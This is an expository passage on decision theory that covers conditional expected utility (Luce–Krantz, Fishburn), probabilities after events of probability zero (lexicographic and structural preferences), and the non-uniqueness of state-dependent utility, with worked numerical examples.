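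1. Since improving one part always improves the whole, and the set of acts is rich enough, the ranking of joined acts on A and B follows the sum of two numbers, one for the part on A and one for the part on B. (With only two non-null events, the proof would need a stronger condition.)
2. Equal differences on A match equal differences on B. Each of the two numbers is therefore a stretched version of one common scale u, on which equally good acts have equal values. Apart from a constant, the sum is p u(f_A) + q u(g_B), and rescaling makes p + q equal to 1.
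3. Let v be the utility of f_A ∪ g_B. By solvability, there are acts h_A and k_B that are each worth v. Joining them gives another act worth v, by the second axiom. The two joined acts are equally good, so their weighted sums must match: p u(f_A) + q u(g_B) = pv + qv = v.

An observer can calculate p from three utilities:

P(A|A∪B) = [u(f_A ∪ g_B) − u(g_B)] / [u(f_A) − u(g_B)].

For the grower, waiting is worth 10 given a cold night without frost, 0 given frost and 4 given a cold night of either kind. The probability that a cold night brings no frost is therefore (4 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.4. Changing the zero or the unit of utility does not change this ratio. The method works only if waiting has different values with and without frost, because if both values were 10, the value given a cold night would be 10 whatever the probability of frost.

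Any other pair of acts on the same two events must give the same weight on A. If the grower picks on A and waits on B, the parts are worth 6 and 0, so with a weight of 0.4 the joined act should be worth 2.4. If the grower values it at 3 instead, the weight is 0.5, and no single probability fits both pairs of acts. Fishburn points out that the third axiom assumes the probability of A given A∪B doesn't depend on the act. It therefore doesn't apply to a grower who can light heaters, since lighting them makes frost less likely. Balch and Fishburn later proposed a theory in which each act has its own probabilities.

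The chain rule comes from grouping three events in different ways. Let C be a mild night and S all three events together. If the observer joins A and B first and then adds C, the utility of the part on A has weight P(A|A∪B) P(A∪B|S). If the observer instead joins A directly to the rest, the weight is P(A|S). The utility of the part on A can vary while the other parts stay fixed, so the two weights must be equal. For the grower, the first weight is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the prior probability of a cold night without frost. The odds for pairs of events must therefore be consistent too. The grower's odds are 2 to 3 for A against B and 3 to 5 for B against C, so they must be 2 to 5 for A against C. The agent with three bets in the first section breaks this rule. In Luce and Krantz's theory, the agent must also rank acts on all three states together, so the conflict will appear somewhere in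 its ranking.

P is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, which is the same for every event. An observer can therefore compare utility differences across suppositions, which is impossible with a separate representation for each event.

These utilities belong to acts, so Luce and Krantz added two more axioms to give each consequence a single utility. First, for every consequence c, the ranking must include a constant act c_A, which yields c in every state of some event A. Second, if the ranking includes both c_A and c_B, the two must be equally good. An observer can then define u(c) as u(c_A), divide any act with finitely many consequences into constant pieces, and apply the averaging formula to calculate its utility.

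Spohn regards the theory without these last two axioms as Luce and Krantz's real advance over Savage, because it lets the value of a consequence depend on the state. A hot drink can be worth more on a frosty night than on a mild one. P is still unique, because comparisons across events put the utilities for different states on a common scale. Spohn also identifies an intermediate case, in which u(c_A) + u(d_B) = u(c_B) + u(d_A) for all consequences c and d. The utility of an act is then the sum of a value for the event and an expected value for the consequences. This would fit a grower who gets the same extra enjoyment from a mild night whatever happens to the crop. It would not fit the hot drink, because frost adds more to the value of a hot drink than to that of a cold one.

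### Two later versions

Luce soon simplified the theory. He thought that several of the 1971 axioms were complex and "a bit artificial", and that the proof was very long. Luce (1972), in *Conditional expected, extensive utility*, added an operation that combines two consequences into one, so that c∗d means receiving both c and d. Two acts can then overlap. Where only one of them applies, the combined act yields that act's consequence, and where both apply, it yields both consequences. As Fishburn reports the representation, the utility of f_A ∗ g_B is

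P(A∖B|A∪B) u(f on A∖B) + P(B∖A|A∪B) u(g on B∖A) + P(A∩B|A∪B) [u(f on A∩B) + u(g on A∩B)],

where A∖B is the part of A outside B. Suppose three states are equally likely, f yields a prize worth 6 in states 1 and 2, and g yields a prize worth 9 in states 2 and 3. The combined act yields 6, 15 and 9, so it is worth 10. If A and B do not overlap, the last term disappears and the formula is the same as in the 1971 theory. The utility scale also has a natural zero, because adding a constant to every utility would break the rule that receiving both prizes is worth the sum of the two.

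That rule is also the theory's main weakness. Luce acknowledges that it conflicts with the evidence for diminishing marginal utility, which is that each additional amount of the same good is worth less. If a full crop is two small crops, the rule gives it a utility of 12, but the grower values it at 10. The grower violates the 1972 theory despite having a joint representation, so an observer who used the theory to test coherence would wrongly conclude that the grower is incoherent.

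Fishburn took a different route in *A Mixture-Set Axiomatization of Conditional Subjective Expected Utility* (1973). His agent ranks pairs xA, where x is an act or a lottery over acts and A is an event. The pair means doing x with the assurance that A holds. Besides completeness, transitivity and some difference in preference, he requires that:

- If xA ∼ zB and yA ∼ wB, then an even chance of x or y given A is as good as an even chance of z or w given B.
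- Small changes in a lottery's odds do not reverse a strict preference.
- If x is at least as good given A as given B, its value given A∪B lies between the two.
- For any two events that do not overlap, some act is better given the first and some act is better given the second.

These conditions yield the same kind of averaging formula, but only for a single act: u(x, A∪B) = p u(xA) + (1 − p) u(xB), where p is again P(A|A∪B). The agent never has to evaluate one act on A joined to a different act on B, and the conditions don't require constant acts. But the observer has to use lotteries with known odds, and the last condition can fail in ordinary cases, as Fishburn admits. It fails for the grower's two options. Waiting is worse given frost than given a cold night without frost, and picking is equally good either way, so neither option is better given frost than without it. Adding an insurance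 policy that pays only after a frost would satisfy the condition.

Even then, the weights may not behave like probabilities. In Luce and Krantz's theory, different groupings of three events must agree because the value of each part can vary independently, but in Fishburn's theory the same act supplies all three parts. If the value of every act given C is a fixed average of its values given A and given B, the weights for the three events can fail to add up to one. Fishburn therefore requires that if some act is equally good given A and B, some act must be equally good given exactly two of the three events. This rules out the fixed average, under which any act that tied on two events would tie on all three. With this condition, the weights are additive and satisfy the chain rule.

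Balch proposed a variant in which a lottery's outcome can also determine which event the agent supposes. This makes the probability easy to find. If waiting given a cold night is as good as a lottery with a 0.4 chance of waiting given a cold night without frost and a 0.6 chance of waiting given frost, then the probability of no frost given a cold night, P(A|A∪B), is 0.4. Fishburn had deliberately avoided such lotteries.

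### Probabilities for the agent's own acts

To illustrate acts that narrow down the states, Luce and Krantz used a traveller who can go from New York to Boston by plane or bus. The event A contains the states that matter to someone who flies, and the event B contains those that matter to someone who takes the bus. Flying with a certain airline is an act f_A, and taking a certain bus line is an act g_B.

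P(A|A∪B) can't be the probability that some state in A occurs, since the airways and the roads will each be in some state whatever the traveller does. The obvious alternative is the probability that the traveller will fly. Spohn objects that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities of the agent's own acts, because they play no part in the decision. An agent compares what it expects from each act and chooses the best one, however probable that choice was. Neither its choices nor its preferences could therefore reveal the probability.

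People do say things like "It's very unlikely that I'll wear shorts outdoors next winter." Spohn replies that the speaker is really predicting that no occasion, such as a heatwave or a large bribe, will make shorts the best choice. Once the speaker has to decide whether to wear them, the remark is out of place.

The objection extends to events that the agent's acts influence. Suppose a smoker thinks the probability of a disease is 0.20 if they smoke and 0.05 if they do not. If a model also assigns the disease an overall probability of 0.11, it implies that the probability of smoking is (0.11 − 0.05)/(0.20 − 0.05) = 0.4, even though nobody specified a probability for that act. Spohn concludes that Luce and Krantz face a dilemma. If acts influence which states occur, P contains hidden probabilities for acts. If they do not, every available act should have a consequence in every state, as in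 Savage's theory, and there is no reason to represent the choice of a plane by an act defined only on A.

Luce and Krantz preferred a reading in which some outside event E, such as the result of spinning a wheel, decides whether the traveller flies or takes the bus, and P(A|A∪B) is the probability of E. This removes the traveller's own choice, but the resulting weights can be hard to interpret. Suppose E has probability 0.4 and foul weather has probability 0.3, independently of E. In an act that combines flying in foul weather with taking the bus in fair weather, the weight on the first part is (0.3 × 0.4)/(0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.22, which is neither the probability of foul weather nor that of E. If E instead has probability 0.5, the weight is 0.3, the probability of foul weather. An experimenter who wants to measure beliefs about the weather should therefore specify that a fair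 coin decides how the traveller goes, instead of leaving the agent to imagine some outside event.

In practice, the agent might also take f_A ∪ g_B as permission to choose. If flying is worth 10 and the bus 4, having the choice is worth 10, so the formula gives flying a weight of 1. The observer would then mistake a preference for a belief. Fishburn raises this problem for theories that average over propositions, where the propositions include the agent's own acts. He doesn't object to an agent assigning probabilities to its acts in itself, but such a theory treats the agent's choice as partly a matter of chance.

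Luce later became wary of mixing choice and chance. Chai, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Reconciling Savage's and Luce's modeling of uncertainty*, quote his warning in 2000 that a choice of how to travel "differs deeply from the statistical risks entailed by that choice". They agree with Spohn that it is hard to make sense of an event that both chance and the agent can select. They suggest that Luce may have abandoned joined acts partly for this reason, and partly because theories that depart from expected utility have no agreed way to weight such acts.

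Chai and colleagues also show that Luce's original concern can be addressed without such acts. With four ways to travel and ten possible outcomes for each, each of Savage's states must specify all four outcomes at once, which makes 10,000 states. But the traveller never needs to know how likely it is that both the plane and the car would have been late. If the model includes only events that concern one way of travelling at a time, the observer needs 36 probabilities instead of 9,999, and none of them is a probability of the traveller's own choice.

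Spohn's objection seems decisive against treating P(A) as a prediction of what the agent will do, but it doesn't affect the theorem. If f_A instead means f after learning A, as Spohn suggests, the averaging formula contains only ordinary conditional probabilities. The theory then loses its intended application to acts that narrow down the states.

### Comparing acts across suppositions

Even on this reading, the agent must compare f given A with g given B, although it will never choose between A and B. Bradley argues that this comparison is not a preference. He likens it to judging the heights of hills. Someone at a fixed point can judge which of two hills is higher, but comparing how high one hill looks from one place with how high another looks from somewhere else means comparing judgements made from different points of view. Bradley allows that an agent may be able to do this, but thinks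 preferences should rank prospects from where the agent stands now.

His own conditional prospects meet that requirement because their value is weighted by the probability of the condition, but this weighting can reverse a ranking. With the status quo at 0, an agent who supposes each event in turn ranks a prize worth 10 on an event of probability 0.1 above a prize worth 3 on an event of probability 0.5. When the agent weights the prizes by those probabilities, the first has the lower expected value, 1 compared with 1.5. An experimenter who asks only whether the agent prefers "the first prize if A" to "the second prize if B" can't tell which of these rankings the answer reflects.

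Chai and colleagues propose a way to infer the cross-event ranking from ordinary choices. Suppose the grower is indifferent between the results of waiting on a cold night and £400, paid only if the night is cold, with everything else unchanged. On a mild night, the grower is indifferent between the results of picking and £600. Since £600 is better than £400, picking given a mild night ranks above waiting given a cold one. For an expected-utility maximiser, the utility of each sum equals the expected utility of the act it replaces, so this ranking is correct.

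But the method assumes that a given sum is worth the same on both nights. If money matters twice as much to the grower after a cold night, perhaps because of heating bills, then £400 then is worth as much as £800 after a mild one. In that case the method ranks the two acts in the wrong order, and the grower's choices between ordinary acts would not reveal the mistake.

Alternatively, an experimenter could ask directly whether the grower would rather learn that the night will be cold and then wait, or learn that it will be mild and then pick. This question makes sense, just as it makes sense to ask which of two pieces of news would be better. But the grower never actually chooses between the two situations, so the answer is evidence about the grower's utilities only if the experimenter has reason to trust the grower's report.

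## Conditional preferences after events of probability zero

Under Savage's definition, an agent is indifferent between all acts given an event of probability zero, and Luce and Krantz leave such events out of their ranking. But agents sometimes learn that something they were certain was false is true, and then have to choose.

Suppose the grower is certain that the river won't flood tonight, but has two free plans in case it does. Their utilities are:

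| Plan | No flood | Shallow flood | Deep flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put out sandbags | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Move the crop uphill | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Both plans have an expected utility of 10, so the grower is indifferent. Given a flood, a grower who assigns probability 3/4 to its being shallow values the sandbags at 6 and would use them. A grower who assigns probability 1/4 values them at 2 and would move the crop. Both growers rank the acts the same way overall, so asking about that ranking can't distinguish them.

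Beliefs of this kind matter a great deal in game theory. Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, discusses a game in which Ann can stop at once, which pays both players 2, or continue. If she continues, she and Bob each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. If both choose B, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose S, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If their choices differ, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, Ann stops because she expects Bob to choose S, and Bob would choose S because he thinks Ann would also choose S if she continued. But Bob is certain that she will stop. An experimenter can't offer Bob a bet after Ann continues, because she never does, and can't condition his initial beliefs on an event of probability zero. Asking Ann to bet on Bob's choice fails too, since she knows the bet can't be settled if she stops.

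The easy remedy is to require every event to have positive probability. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) consider this too restrictive because it excludes equilibria in which each player is certain what the others will do.

### Two ways to describe the missing beliefs

A *conditional probability system* treats conditional probabilities as basic. For each event A on a list of possible suppositions, it contains a probability P(·|A) that puts all its weight on A. The chain rule links these probabilities. If the list includes every non-empty event, the system is a *full conditional probability*. According to *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern 2018), the idea seems to go back to Keynes in 1921. Popper and de Finetti formalised it in the 1930s, and the axioms are essentially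 those of Rényi (1955).

If the first grower's beliefs form such a system, P(flood) is 0 and P(shallow|flood) is 3/4. The chain rule requires P(shallow) = P(shallow|flood) P(flood), or 0 = 3/4 × 0. Any other number in place of 3/4 would also satisfy it, so the belief given a flood is a separate fact about the grower.

Events of probability zero also complicate independence. The grower gives frost a probability of 0.3 and a flood a probability of 0, so frost and a flood together have probability 0, which equals 0.3 × 0. The usual product rule for independent events therefore holds even if the grower would consider frost 90% likely after a flood. Battigalli and Veronesi (1996), in *A Note on Stochastic Independence without Savage-Null Events*, characterise a stronger condition, under which information about floods never changes the conditional probabilities of frost, even if that information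 had probability zero.

News of a flood contradicts something the grower was sure of, so the grower has to revise a belief, not just refine it. The AGM axioms are logicians' standard rules for such revisions. Coussement, de Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change*, show that full conditional probabilities satisfy all of them.

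Blume and his co-authors describe the beliefs in layers instead. A *lexicographic probability system* is a list of probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The agent compares acts by their expected utility under p₁, uses p₂ only to break ties, and uses p₃ only to break any ties that remain. With the states in the order no flood, shallow, deep, the first grower's layers are

p₁ = (1, 0, 0) and p₂ = (0, 3/4, 1/4).

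Sandbags then score 10 on the first layer and 6 on the second, while moving the crop scores 10 and 5, so the grower prefers sandbags even before any flood. But if sandbags reduced utility on a dry night by 0.001, the grower would reject them however much they helped in a flood.

To convert layers into probabilities conditional on an event, we take the first layer that gives the event positive probability and condition it on the event. To convert back, we use the beliefs given all the states as the first layer. Each later layer is the beliefs given the states that have probability zero in every earlier layer. Halpern proves that, for a finite set of states, this correspondence is one-to-one if no state has positive probability in two layers. Battigalli and Veronesi show that beliefs given pairs of states determine the whole system of conditional beliefs. An experimenter could therefore recover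 all the grower's beliefs about floods from three comparisons: no flood against shallow, no flood against deep, and shallow against deep.

Overlapping layers contain information that conditional probabilities leave out. In a coin example from Blume and colleagues, the first layer gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each, and the second gives 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to the coin landing on its edge. The agent prefers $1 on heads to $1 on tails, but prefers $1.01 on tails to $1 on heads. If the second layer put all its weight on the edge, the conditional probabilities would be the same, but the agent would be indifferent between the two $1 bets. With the original second layer, an observer who tried to measure the agent's probabilities by adjusting one prize until the agent was indifferent would never find such a prize.

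The correspondence can also fail when there are infinitely many states. Halpern gives an example, due to Robert Stalnaker, in which an agent who supposes that a number is in some finite set considers all the numbers in that set equally likely. If the supposition excludes only finitely many numbers, the agent gives every finite set probability zero. A matching layer would have to give every number the same positive probability, and these probabilities would add up to more than one.

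To derive the layers from preferences, Blume and colleagues keep Anscombe and Aumann's requirements of completeness, transitivity and independence, but require continuity only given each single state. They also require the agent to rank lotteries the same way given every state, so no state is irrelevant. Savage's definition then yields a useful ranking given every event. The agent also never chooses an act if another is at least as good in every state and better in one. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser might choose such an act if it were worse only in a state with probability zero.

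### Recovering the beliefs from an incomplete ranking

A lexicographic agent with a complete ranking must judge the relative likelihood of any two remote possibilities. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026) drops this requirement. Its theory uses only the agent's initial ranking of acts and a finite list of *conditioning events* that the agent might observe.

Its central idea is the *implausible event*. N is implausible given E if, whenever the agent prefers a prize y to a prize z given E, it also prefers y to a bet that pays x if N occurs and z otherwise, no matter how good x is. The agent may still strictly prefer a bet on N to no bet when it has nothing to lose. In practice, an observer can establish only that N is very unlikely. If an agent that values money in proportion to its amount prefers a sure $1 to a bet that pays $1,000,000 if N occurs, its probability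 for N is below one in a million, but no finite number of such choices shows that the probability is zero.

Siniscalchi's main example is a car manufacturer that can research batteries, fuel cells or neither. Research reveals whether a technology is viable, and the firm can then develop it or research the other. The firm is virtually certain that neither is viable. Conditional on one being viable, the firm is certain that the other is not. The conditioning events are the set of all states and the events that batteries are viable, that batteries are not viable, that fuel cells are viable, and that fuel cells are not viable.

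Siniscalchi calls a sequence of ordinary probabilities a *perturbation* if each one gives every conditioning event positive probability and their conditional probabilities converge to the firm's. The firm's *structural preference* ranks plan f above plan g exactly when, in every perturbation, f has higher expected utility than g from some point on.

A system of conditional beliefs is *consistent* if it has at least one perturbation. The agent with three bets from the first section has none, because its odds for the three pairs of states conflict.

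Suppose either technology would earn the firm 100 if viable. If research costs the firm 1, the expected earnings shrink towards zero along every perturbation while the expected cost approaches 1, so the firm does no research. If a subsidy covers the full cost, the expected earnings are tiny but always positive, so the firm strictly prefers researching either technology to doing nothing. It also prefers, in advance, a plan to develop batteries at once if they prove viable over a plan to pay for fuel-cell research first. This preference reveals the firm's belief that if batteries are viable, an event of probability zero, fuel cells are not.

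The firm can't rank researching batteries against researching fuel cells, because two perturbations both fit its conditional beliefs but give opposite rankings. The first gives "only batteries are viable" a probability of 1/(k+1) and "only fuel cells are viable" a probability of 1/(k+1)², for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At k = 99, researching batteries is worth 1 and researching fuel cells is worth 0.01. The second perturbation swaps the two probabilities, which reverses the ranking.

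The firm is not indifferent either. Even if batteries would earn 200, the second perturbation eventually favours fuel cells, so the firm still has no ranking. If "no ranking" meant indifference, 200 from batteries would be as good as 100 from fuel cells, which would be as good as 100 from batteries. But the firm strictly prefers 200 from batteries to 100 from batteries. So the theory has to allow an incomplete ranking.

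Archimedean continuity also fails. The firm prefers a sure 1 to a bet that pays 200 if batteries are viable, and prefers that bet to one that pays 100. Continuity would require the firm to prefer the 200 bet to some lottery that gives a small chance of the sure 1 and otherwise the 100 bet. But even a one-in-a-million chance of the sure 1 is worth at least 0.000001, and the value of the 200 bet eventually falls below that.

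Different conditional beliefs can close the gap in the ranking. Suppose the firm thinks fuel cells have an even chance of being viable given that batteries are, and is certain that batteries are viable given that fuel cells are. Both being viable is then half as likely as batteries being viable, and just as likely as fuel cells being viable. Viable batteries are therefore about twice as likely as viable fuel cells towards the end of every perturbation, so the firm prefers to research batteries if the two would earn the same.

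The eight axioms fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Axioms |
|---|---|
| Retain the parts of expected-utility theory that apply to all acts | The ranking is transitive and places no act above itself. Mixing two acts with the same third act does not change their order. Making an act no worse in any state never costs it its place above another act. |
| Measure utility | The ranking of prizes is complete, in the sense that the absence of a strict preference behaves like indifference. Given each conditioning event, it is also continuous. |
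| Make every conditioning event matter | Given each conditioning event, the agent strictly prefers some prize to another. |
| Confine departures from expected utility to implausible events | Remove from any conditioning event all the conditioning events that are implausible given it. Given what remains, the ranking of acts is complete in the same sense. It is also continuous. |

The independence condition in the first group makes Savage's conditional rankings well defined. By Theorem 1, any ranking that satisfies the eight axioms determines a utility, unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, and a unique consistent system of conditional beliefs. Given any conditioning event, an event has probability zero exactly when it is implausible. The proof finds a utility and a probability for the plausible part of each conditioning event, then shows that these probabilities form a consistent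 system.

Siniscalchi describes structural preference as the minimal departure from expected utility that allows an observer to identify these beliefs. This means that an agent that satisfies the axioms must share every strict preference of the structural preference built from its utility and beliefs, but may have others too. For example, a firm could place f above g whenever f has the higher expected utility at every step of the first perturbation. It would satisfy all eight axioms and prefer batteries to fuel cells, yet an observer would recover the same utility and conditional beliefs from its ranking. A ninth axiom excludes such extra preferences. Roughly, it requires that if f is preferred to g, then for every state where f yields a worse outcome, f is better by a clear margin given some conditioning event that contains that state. The firm's preference for batteries violates this axiom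 because batteries are not better by such a margin given any conditioning event that contains "only fuel cells are viable".

When two acts differ in expected utility given an event, as calculated from the recovered utility and beliefs, the agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility given that event. When they tie, the agent may still strictly prefer one, as the firm prefers free research to none. The theorem therefore gives a joint representation except for how the agent breaks ties.

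### Taking the conditional rankings as given

In 1986, Roger Myerson instead gave the agent a separate, complete and continuous ranking for every non-empty event, so the first grower can be indifferent between the plans overall and still prefer sandbags given a flood. Petturiti and Vantaggi extend this theory to lotteries whose odds the agent knows only in part.

Their example is an investor choosing between instruments that can lose €50, break even or gain €100. The investor knows that instrument 1 gains €100 in 30% of cases and that instrument 2 loses €50 in 20% of cases, but knows nothing more about them or about instrument 3. A *belief function* gives each set of results the lowest probability compatible with this information. For instrument 1, this probability is 0.3 for a gain, 0.7 for either a loss or breaking even, and 0 for a loss alone. A *generalised act* assigns one of these partly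 known lotteries to each state.

A pessimist values each unresolved set at its worst member. If utility equals money, instrument 1 is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−50) = −5, instrument 2 is worth −10 and instrument 3 is worth −50. An optimist, who uses the best member, values them at 30, 70 and 100 and so ranks them in the opposite order.

Suppose that, given a war between North Korea and the United States, one strategy holds instrument 3 if Italian GDP rises and instrument 1 if it does not, while another holds instrument 3 either way. If the pessimistic investor considers the two GDP outcomes equally likely given a war, then the first strategy is worth −27.5 given a war and the second is worth −50. The comparison makes sense even if the investor is certain that there will be no war.

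The first section outlined the proof of their theorem. Each of the nine axioms has its own part in it:

| Axiom | Role |
|---|---|
| Completeness and transitivity, continuity, independence (three axioms) | Give an expected-utility formula for each supposition |
| Monotonicity | Lets the same utility apply in all states, so that probability can be separated from it |
| Non-triviality: on every supposition, some act is better than another | Gives the agent beliefs even given events of probability zero |
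| Relevance: given H, only results inside H matter | Puts all the probability given H on H |
| Weak dynamic consistency: an act that is at least as good given each of two events that do not overlap is at least as good given their union | Connects beliefs across suppositions |
| State neutrality: single states do not change the ranking of fixed prospects | Connects utilities across suppositions |
| Pessimistic indifference: only the worst result in each unresolved set matters | Reduces the utility of sets to the utility of single results |

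The chain rule holds even when events have probability zero, as its derivation shows. Let A be part of B, and B part of C. Given B, a bet on A is as good as a lottery that gives a bet on B with probability P(A|B) and otherwise nothing. Given the part of C outside B, both yield nothing. By weak dynamic consistency, the two are equally good given C, so P(A|C) = P(A|B) P(B|C). This derivation does not require dividing by P(B|C), which may be zero. The theorem's unique probability is therefore defined for every supposition.

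If an agent is indifferent between two acts given one event and strictly prefers the first act given another, weak dynamic consistency still allows indifference given the union of the two events, as with the grower and the flood plans. In the theories of Siniscalchi and of Blume and colleagues, the agent would strictly prefer the first act given the union.

In Petturiti and Vantaggi's theory too, a strict preference that holds given each of the two events must also hold given their union, because the value given the union is an average of the two separate values. Their *Conditional decisions under objective and subjective ambiguity in Dempster-Shafer theory* describes an investor who violates this. The investor prefers one strategy both given a Covid-19 lockdown next year and given none, but is indifferent between the two strategies overall. No full conditional probability fits these preferences,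 so the paper extends the model to let beliefs about the states be ambiguous as well.

### The price of each approach

Siniscalchi's objection to Myerson's approach is that nobody can observe one agent's choices given two events that can't both happen. The problem is worse for events of probability zero, because the agent expects never to act on its answer. If an expected-utility maximiser is certain that there will be no flood, a reward that depends on a flood gives it no reason to answer carefully, so the experimenter has to ask directly and trust the reply.

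Siniscalchi's approach uses real choices made in advance, but it requires the agent to care about events it considers implausible. The grower who is indifferent between the flood plans violates the third group of axioms if a flood is a conditioning event, and reveals nothing about floods. If the firm's ranking of batteries and fuel cells is incomplete and an experimenter makes it choose, it will pick one, and the experimenter may wrongly infer that the firm considers that technology more likely to be viable. Siniscalchi suggests that checking the ninth axiom could expose some of these false preferences, and that experimenters could adapt methods that allow participants not to choose.

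For games, Siniscalchi designed an experiment in which the advance choices can affect what players receive. Each player reports a complete plan for the game and chooses between a bet on the others' plans and a guaranteed payment, both of which apply only if those plans would allow play to reach a given point. The experimenter then selects one player at random, who plays the game while the experimenter carries out the others' reported plans. The selected player receives, with equal chances, the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet or payment, or a small bonus for having played as reported. Because Bob has reported a plan, Ann's bet on his choice no longer depends on whether she continues. If Bob has structural preferences, he has a strict reason to bet according to what he believes Ann would do if she continued, but he has no such reason if he maximises expected utility and is certain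 that she will stop.

Offering a small payment, a common way to distinguish a strict preference from indifference, doesn't work here because a grower who strictly prefers sandbags but considers a flood implausible would still give them up for a sure penny. The experimenter has to vary what the plans yield in a flood instead. If moving the crop were worth more than 6 in either kind of flood, a grower with structural preferences who gives a shallow flood probability 3/4 would switch to that plan. A grower who is indifferent to everything that happens in a flood would have no reason to switch at any value.

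## When the same preferences fit several pairs of probability and utility

Suppose an agent can bet on next winter being mild or on its being hard, the prize is the same warm coat either way, and the agent is indifferent between the bets. It may think the two kinds of winter equally likely and value the coat equally in both, or it may think a mild winter four times as likely and value the coat four times as much in a hard one. Even an agent with a joint representation may therefore have many of them, and an observer needs more information to choose between them.

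### Utilities that depend on the state

Suppose that having no coat is worth 0 in either winter. These two pairs of probability and utility then fit the agent equally well:

| | P(mild) | P(hard) | Coat in a mild winter | Coat in a hard winter | Value of each bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second pair | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The second utility is *state-dependent*, meaning that it gives the same consequence different values in different states. An agent's choices between acts depend only on the products of probability and utility, so an observer can replace P with any other probability Q that is positive in the same states and adjust the utility to compensate:

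v(x, s) = P(s) u(x, s) / Q(s).

Rankings within an event cannot separate the two pairs. Given E, the expected utility of an act f under Q and v is

Σ_E [Q(s)/Q(E)] v(f(s), s) = [P(E)/Q(E)] Σ_E [P(s)/P(E)] u(f(s), s).

The factor P(E)/Q(E) is the same for every act, so the order does not change. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) point out in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* that watching the agent learn does not help either. Suppose a forecast of a mild winter is three times as likely before a mild winter as before a hard one. After this forecast, the probability of a mild winter is 0.75 on the first pair and about 0.92 on the second, but on both pairs the bet on a mild winter is now worth three times as much as the other bet.

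The factor differs from one event to another, so a ranking across events can distinguish the pairs. An agent with the first pair values a coat equally given a mild winter and given a hard one, while an agent with the second values it more given a hard one. This is how Luce and Krantz's theorem can give a unique probability even when utility depends on the state.

Savage's theorem also gives a unique probability, but only among representations whose utility is the same in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* by Karni traces this uniqueness to an implicit assumption that an act with the same consequence in every state also has the same utility in every state. Some violations of this assumption also violate Savage's axioms, but others do not. Karni and Schmeidler give an example of the first kind, about someone considering life insurance. This person is equally likely to be alive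 or dead, and their utility is their wealth if alive but only its square root if dead. Let F be an event of probability 1/20 in which they are alive, and G an event of probability 1/3 in which they are dead. A bet that pays $100 has an expected utility of 5 on F and about 3.3 on G, so they prefer to bet on F. If the prize is $25, the expected utilities are 1.25 and about 1.7, so they prefer to bet on G. This violates Savage's requirement that the prize should not affect which event someone prefers to bet on. However, someone for whom a hard winter multiplies the utility of every prize by four shows no such reversal and satisfies all of Savage's axioms.

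Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) described a case in which two observers who each assume a constant utility infer different probabilities from the same preferences. Suppose that a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on the state, and that an agent is indifferent between winning $1 in the first state, in the second or in the third. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same utility in every state infers a probability of 1/3 for each. An observer who assumes instead that a yen has the same utility in every state, and that utility is proportional to the amount, sees prizes of 100, 125 and 150 yen and infers probabilities of about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. A dollar and a yen cannot both have constant utility when the exchange rate varies, but the agent's choices do not show which of them does, if either.

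Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, concludes that the standard axioms do not provide a satisfactory behavioural basis for measuring probability. He adds that the probabilities may depend on the act, which is a less familiar source of non-uniqueness. An agent indifferent between betting on state 1 and on state 2 may think each has probability 1/2, or may think that whichever state it bets on becomes more likely.

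### Acts with the same consequence in every state

Savage's method needs *constant acts*, which yield the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, argue that many of these acts are impossible, even in Savage's own examples. In one, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. One possible consequence is a six-egg omelette, so Savage's derivation of utility requires an impossible act that yields this omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Replacing each consequence with a sum of money would avoid the problem, but Gaifman and Liu object that the theory would then lose its main attraction, its ability to evaluate consequences other than money.

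Their solution uses the fact that Savage's derivation of probability needs only two constant acts, one that always yields a better consequence ("good") and one that always yields a worse one ("bad"). For any act f that ranks between them, there is an event E such that f is as good as getting "good" if E occurs and "bad" otherwise. The utility of f is then the probability of E. If breaking the egg into the bowl is as good as a 0.7 chance of $20 and otherwise nothing, its utility is 0.7, and finding it doesn't require anyone to imagine an omelette made with a rotten egg. Gaifman and Liu prove that this is enough for any problem with finitely many events, acts and consequences.

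This removes the impossible acts but leaves the problem of state-dependence. Two observers will still infer different probabilities if one uses $0 and $1 as the two constant consequences and the other uses 0 and 100 yen.

### Choosing one probability

Karni and Schmeidler weaken the axiom that the insurance example violates. They divide the states into finitely many groups, such as those in which the person is alive and those in which they are dead, and require only that the agent's comparisons of bets within each group not depend on the prize. The relative probabilities of states in the same group are then unique. The probabilities of the groups can be any positive numbers that add to one, provided the utilities change to compensate. Someone who spends a lot on life insurance may think an early death likely, or may care a great deal about how much money their family would have to live on.

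To select one probability, Karni and Schmeidler require a small gain from the agent's current wealth to add the same utility in every state. In the insurance example, an extra dollar adds 0.5 to expected utility if the person is alive. If the person is dead, it adds 0.05 at a wealth of $25 and 0.025 at a wealth of $100. The selected probability of death is therefore 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, for the poorer person and about 0.05 for the richer one, although the example started with a probability of 0.5 for both.

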